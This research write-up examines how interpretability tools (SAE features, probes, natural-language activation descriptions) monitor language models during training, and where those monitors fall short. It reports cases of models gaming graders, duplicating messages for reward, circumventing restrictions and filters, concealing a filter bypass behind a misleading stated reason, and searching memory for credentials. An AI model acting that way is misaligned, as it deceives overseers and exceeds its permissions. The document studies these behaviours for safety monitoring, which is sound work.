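Anthropic trained an SAE on the middle layer of one snapshot of a model saved during post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The researchers checked that the SAE's reconstruction error and sparsity stayed stable on other snapshots, then ran an early snapshot and the final model on eight sets of text. They ranked features by how much their average value per token rose from the early snapshot to the final model.

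Several features for fake or fictional content were among the ten that rose most on tests that tempt the model to misbehave. One test used "synthetic honeypots", invented scenarios in which an AI agent has a motive and an opportunity to do something wrong. On that test, a feature for fake or suspicious content rose more than any other, and one for machine-generated text ranked ninth.

The honeypot result is the easiest to interpret because the researchers measured it on the prompts alone. Both snapshots processed identical text, so the increase must come from the model's activations, apart from any dictionary mismatch. On the other misbehaviour tests, the measurements included responses, and Anthropic does not specify whether both snapshots processed the same ones. The final model more often wrote that a scenario looked like a test, and the features may have responded partly to those statements.

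Features hardly changed on the control set of ordinary pretraining-style documents, so training did not shift activations across the whole dictionary. Random chat questions produced large changes, but mostly in features for the format of a conversation, such as one for the colon after "Human". Formatting features were also among those that increased most on the honeypots, where one for colons in structured data ranked sixth.

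The honeypots closely resembled scenarios that Anthropic had used in training. The model may therefore have learned to represent this kind of scenario as fake without becoming better at recognising tests in general. A reference panel that leaks into the training data causes the same problem. Anthropic suggests that the model could probably already recognise tests near the start of post-training, and that training made this recognition more prominent.

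### Monitoring Claude Mythos Preview during training

For Mythos Preview, Anthropic looked for individual cases of bad behaviour during reinforcement learning. The monitor worked in five steps:

1. Choose features for concepts listed in advance, including reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the task as intended), deception, unsafe behaviour, evaluation awareness and distress. The researchers used pairs of contrasting texts to find these features, and later added others that they noticed in individual transcripts.
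2. Periodically sample transcripts from post-training and record each feature's highest value in each transcript.
3. Flag a transcript if that value is in the top 1% relative to a calibration set.
4. Have Claude group the flagged transcripts and discard groups with an innocent explanation, such as a model reading about deception or writing fiction.
5. Have Claude filter the remaining groups for worrying behaviour, and have people review the worst cases.

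In one flagged transcript, a "strategic manipulation" feature was active while the model searched the file system for the task's grading criteria, which it eventually found. In another, the model got around a restriction by opening an application finder and running shell commands from there. In a third, a bug had left the model without a tool for deleting files, so it emptied them instead. A feature for guilt over moral wrongdoing was active while it planned this. Anthropic sometimes fixed training problems that it found through the monitor, but never used feature values directly as a training signal.

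These cases show that the monitor can find behaviour worth investigating, but not how often it misses it. Anthropic does not report firing rates over time. The analyses also used several early versions of the model, which may have behaved differently from the final one.

Tracking these flags over time would require care. A top-1% threshold flags about 1% of ordinary transcripts for each feature, so with 50 unrelated features, about 40% of ordinary transcripts would get at least one flag. Flags could also become more common just because transcripts got longer, as firing rates can rise when conversations get longer.

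Even with equal lengths, a trend's cause would be unclear, because the model that produces the activations also writes much of the text. In the notation of the crossed comparison, the monitor measures $F(M_t, P_t)$, where $M_t$ is the model at training step $t$ and $P_t$ includes what that model wrote. Suppose a feature passes its threshold in 1.0% of early transcripts and 3.0% of late ones. If running the early model on the late transcripts gives 2.6%, most of the rise comes from the text. If it gives 1.1%, most of the rise depends on how the late model's activations differ from the early model's.

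For a safety monitor, a change in the text can be the more important finding, since the text records what the model did. But $P_t$ also includes task instructions and tool results. If developers add harder tasks halfway through training, the feature may become more active because the model meets more obstacles, even if it responds to each one as before. Comparing results on the same tasks throughout training would remove this ambiguity.

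### From SAE features to probes and written descriptions

By June 2026, Anthropic had extended the monitoring but relied less on SAEs. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes probes trained for particular concerns. The researchers ran these probes on every transcript, rather than on samples, during most of post-training. They kept the automatic grouping, the human review and the rule against using scores directly as a training signal.

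They also used a natural language autoencoder, which includes a model that describes activations in words. For example, Mythos 5 once split a web address into fragments to get past a filter, while its visible reasoning described the step as a network check. The autoencoder described the fragments as a trick to bypass the filter. Anthropic cautions that these descriptions can contain invented details and do not establish that Mythos 5 was reasoning about the concepts they mention.

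The researchers tried and failed to use SAEs to measure "grader awareness", meaning signs that the model represents its work as something that will be graded. They suggest that the SAEs may have lacked the relevant features or that their method of interpreting features was inadequate. Similarly, in the earlier analysis of Mythos Preview, written descriptions of the model's activations repeatedly mentioned a grader when it deleted a test file, but Anthropic found no SAE feature for grader awareness. A monitor that followed only SAE features could have missed the concept.

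Anthropic found that grader awareness increased during the training of a version of Mythos 5 other than the final one, in coding tasks where the model could most easily exploit its grader. Two of the three measures of grader awareness used descriptions of the model's activations, and the third used a monitor that read only the model's written reasoning. The third measure also rose, which suggests that the text changed and that the trend does not come from activations alone.

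A probe's name, like a feature's label, can be a poor guide to why a transcript triggered it. For example, a probe for "feeling bored" flagged a case of reward hacking.

In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 applied the written descriptions to transcripts that behavioural monitors had already flagged as suspicious, mostly from an early snapshot of the model. The most prominent theme was that the model represented a task as graded. Because the transcripts had all been flagged, they cannot show how common such representations were overall. The analysis of the model's internals describes no SAE features.

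### Gemma reading another model's games

Yan and colleagues trained Qwen3-235B-A22B, an open model, to play Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate, form alliances and sometimes betray one another. They did two training runs, and only one improved the model's play. The runs produced 6,400 trajectories, which are complete records of the agent's messages, actions and results. The researchers sampled 900 trajectories from each run, but most analyses used only the successful run.

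They ran the records through Gemma 3 27B, an unchanged model from Google, and used a published SAE of about 262,000 features to read Gemma's activations rather than Qwen's. They kept only the feature values on text the Qwen agent wrote. For each feature in each trajectory, they recorded whether it fired and its highest value, mean and sum, then tested how each measure changed over the 25 training steps. A language model then described the features and grouped related ones into "meta-features".

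One meta-feature showed that the agent, which played France, increasingly wrote as Napoleon and used royal titles, especially after a sharp rise at step 13. The agent's reward included 0.02 points for each message it sent during part of each turn. It began to send duplicate messages, which increased its reward, and to write duplicate diary entries, which did not. A search for matching text patterns confirmed both kinds of duplication.

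Gemma and the dictionary stayed fixed, so these trends must come from changes in the text, as with PuLSE's fixed embedding model. They do not show how Qwen represented Napoleon or duplicate messages.

The text that changed may not be the agent's own, because Gemma's activation on each word also depends on the preceding text, which includes game reports and other players' messages. A better player reaches different positions on the board, which may change the feature activations on its messages even if it writes in the same style. Summed activations also increase with the amount the agent writes. For the Napoleon features, keyword counts adjusted for length followed the activations closely, so length alone is an unlikely explanation.

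The features also distinguished the two runs before the rewards did. From step 6, a classifier using 20 features could separate trajectories from the two runs, scoring a random trajectory from one run higher than a random trajectory from the other at least 80% of the time. The rewards separated only at step 9. Most of the signal came from one feature, for correct use of the tool that ends a phase of the game. The model in the unsuccessful run never learned to use that tool.

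This is weaker evidence of an early warning than it seems. The classifier had labels identifying each run, and almost any lasting difference between two runs would separate them. Someone watching a single run would not have known that this feature predicted failure. Counting how often the agent called the tool correctly might have revealed the same problem without an SAE.

Yan and colleagues also tested whether the descriptions helped language models distinguish early text from late text. The models compared two short passages, first without a description and then with one. The description significantly improved accuracy for 26 of 29 meta-features and 9 of 20 single features. The test was easier than ordinary monitoring because one passage in each pair came from text on which the feature had fired.

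Among 32 human participants, a description of how the agent divided the map into spheres of influence raised accuracy by 52 percentage points, but one about switching to foreign languages lowered it by 28 points, partly because several pairs contained no foreign language. Experts had rated meta-features as highly helpful, so people may not be able to use a description even if it is convincing.

### Whether the features that changed most were the ones that mattered

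OpenAI researchers studied emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, makes a model give malicious answers to unrelated questions. They compared the activations of GPT-4o's features before and after fine-tuning, but used the changes only to choose candidates. They then tested these by steering (adding a feature's direction to the model's activations or subtracting it). A "toxic persona" feature controlled the misaligned answers most strongly and could help predict whether a model would give them. The causal evidence comes from the steering, since a feature's activation can rise without affecting the answers.

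Attribution offers another way to choose candidates, and OpenAI adopted it in later work. It estimates how much each feature contributed to a particular output. As in the earlier approximation for removing a feature, the contribution is $a_j = z_j g_j$, where $g_j$ is how much the output changes when the feature's value $z_j$ rises slightly. With bars for averages, as in Kitagawa's method, an update changes the contribution by

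$$\Delta a_j = \bar g_j\,\Delta z_j + \bar z_j\,\Delta g_j$$

A ranking by activation change uses only $\Delta z_j$. Suppose a formatting feature rises from 1 to 5 with a $g_j$ of 0.01, so its contribution grows by 0.04. Another feature stays at 3 while its $g_j$ rises from 0.1 to 0.3, so its contribution grows by 0.6. The ranking would put the formatting feature first and leave out the other feature, even though the other feature's contribution grew more.

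In Mythos Preview, Anthropic found that the causal effects of individual features often changed during post-training. The researchers struggled to find a clear correlation between a feature's effect under steering and the change in its activation. Searching the training data for key phrases sometimes explained a bad behaviour better than the features did, because training had directly rewarded similar actions.

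Whether a feature encourages or suppresses a behaviour can also depend on how strongly it is active. In one transcript, Mythos Preview searched a computer's memory for login credentials while a feature for unsafe and risky code was active. Moderately strengthening the feature made the model refuse to continue. Weakening it also reduced the search, but the model instead pursued the task by ordinary means. In other settings, a moderate increase encouraged the bad action and a larger one suppressed it. A rise in this feature therefore does not show whether the behaviour has become more likely. Attribution is similarly limited because $g_j$ describes only the effects of small changes.

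The results for Sonnet 4.5 support ranking by change more strongly. Anthropic tested 14 directions related to fiction or testing by suppressing each one on 100 honeypot prompts. Four were features that had risen during training. Without intervention, the model described the scenario as a test in over 80% of cases and never misbehaved. Suppressing any of the 14 made such statements less common, and suppressing some raised misbehaviour, to at most 8–9%. Ten random features, suppressed with the same strength, had less effect on the statements and caused no misbehaviour.

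However, the researchers had picked the four rising features because their meanings seemed relevant. They did not test whether the formatting features that also rose had any effect. The experiment therefore supports choosing features by both change and meaning, but does not show that the size of a change predicts importance. The effect also varied between tests. It was only a few percentage points on a test about sabotaging research, and zero on one about financial crimes.

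The features explained little of the model's ordinary variation in behaviour. Anthropic collected 1,000 responses from the earlier snapshot, which still misbehaved occasionally. Among responses that did not mention a test, the four features predicted misbehaviour only slightly better than chance.

In the Diplomacy study, Yan and colleagues tested usefulness another way, by adding ten behaviours suggested by meta-features to the prompt of an untrained Qwen model. Its average score rose from 38.2 to 43.7, which they report as significant (p = 0.006). They describe ten games per condition, but if the reported spreads are standard deviations, that p-value matches 20 games per condition, and with ten it would be just above 0.05. They also added all ten behaviours together, so the test cannot show which of them helped.

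### Little evidence from live traffic

Most of these results concern training or staged tests. In Anthropic's Mythos Preview analysis, the data closest to live traffic are 465 transcripts from internal use of Claude Code, which served as a control. In about 2,700 model turns from these transcripts, Anthropic found seven with signs that the model represented the situation as a test, and none in which the model said so. In simulated safety audits, 7.6% of turns showed such awareness in some form. The evidence came mainly from written descriptions of activations, not SAE features.

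The rate is imprecise because it is based on only seven cases. The 95% interval would run from about 0.1% to 0.5% if the turns were independent, but turns from the same transcript are probably related. Anthropic also warns that the rate could be higher in higher-stakes deployments. The comparison shows how much the choice of inputs matters, but not whether the rate changed over time.

Anthropic likewise reports that Mythos 5 showed less grader awareness in deployment settings than in training. It also reports that Opus 5 tried to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions or, more rarely, to access a service illegitimately, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions in internal use. That figure measures how often the behaviour occurred, not how often any feature fired.

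Rakuten's detector of personal data runs on live messages, but Goodfire's published results compare the accuracy of classifiers and do not follow features over time. PuLSE covers three years, but its inputs are public posts about ChatGPT. None of these studies follows an SAE feature through months of live traffic and several model updates, so they do not show how often a monitor that did this would raise false alarms or miss real changes.
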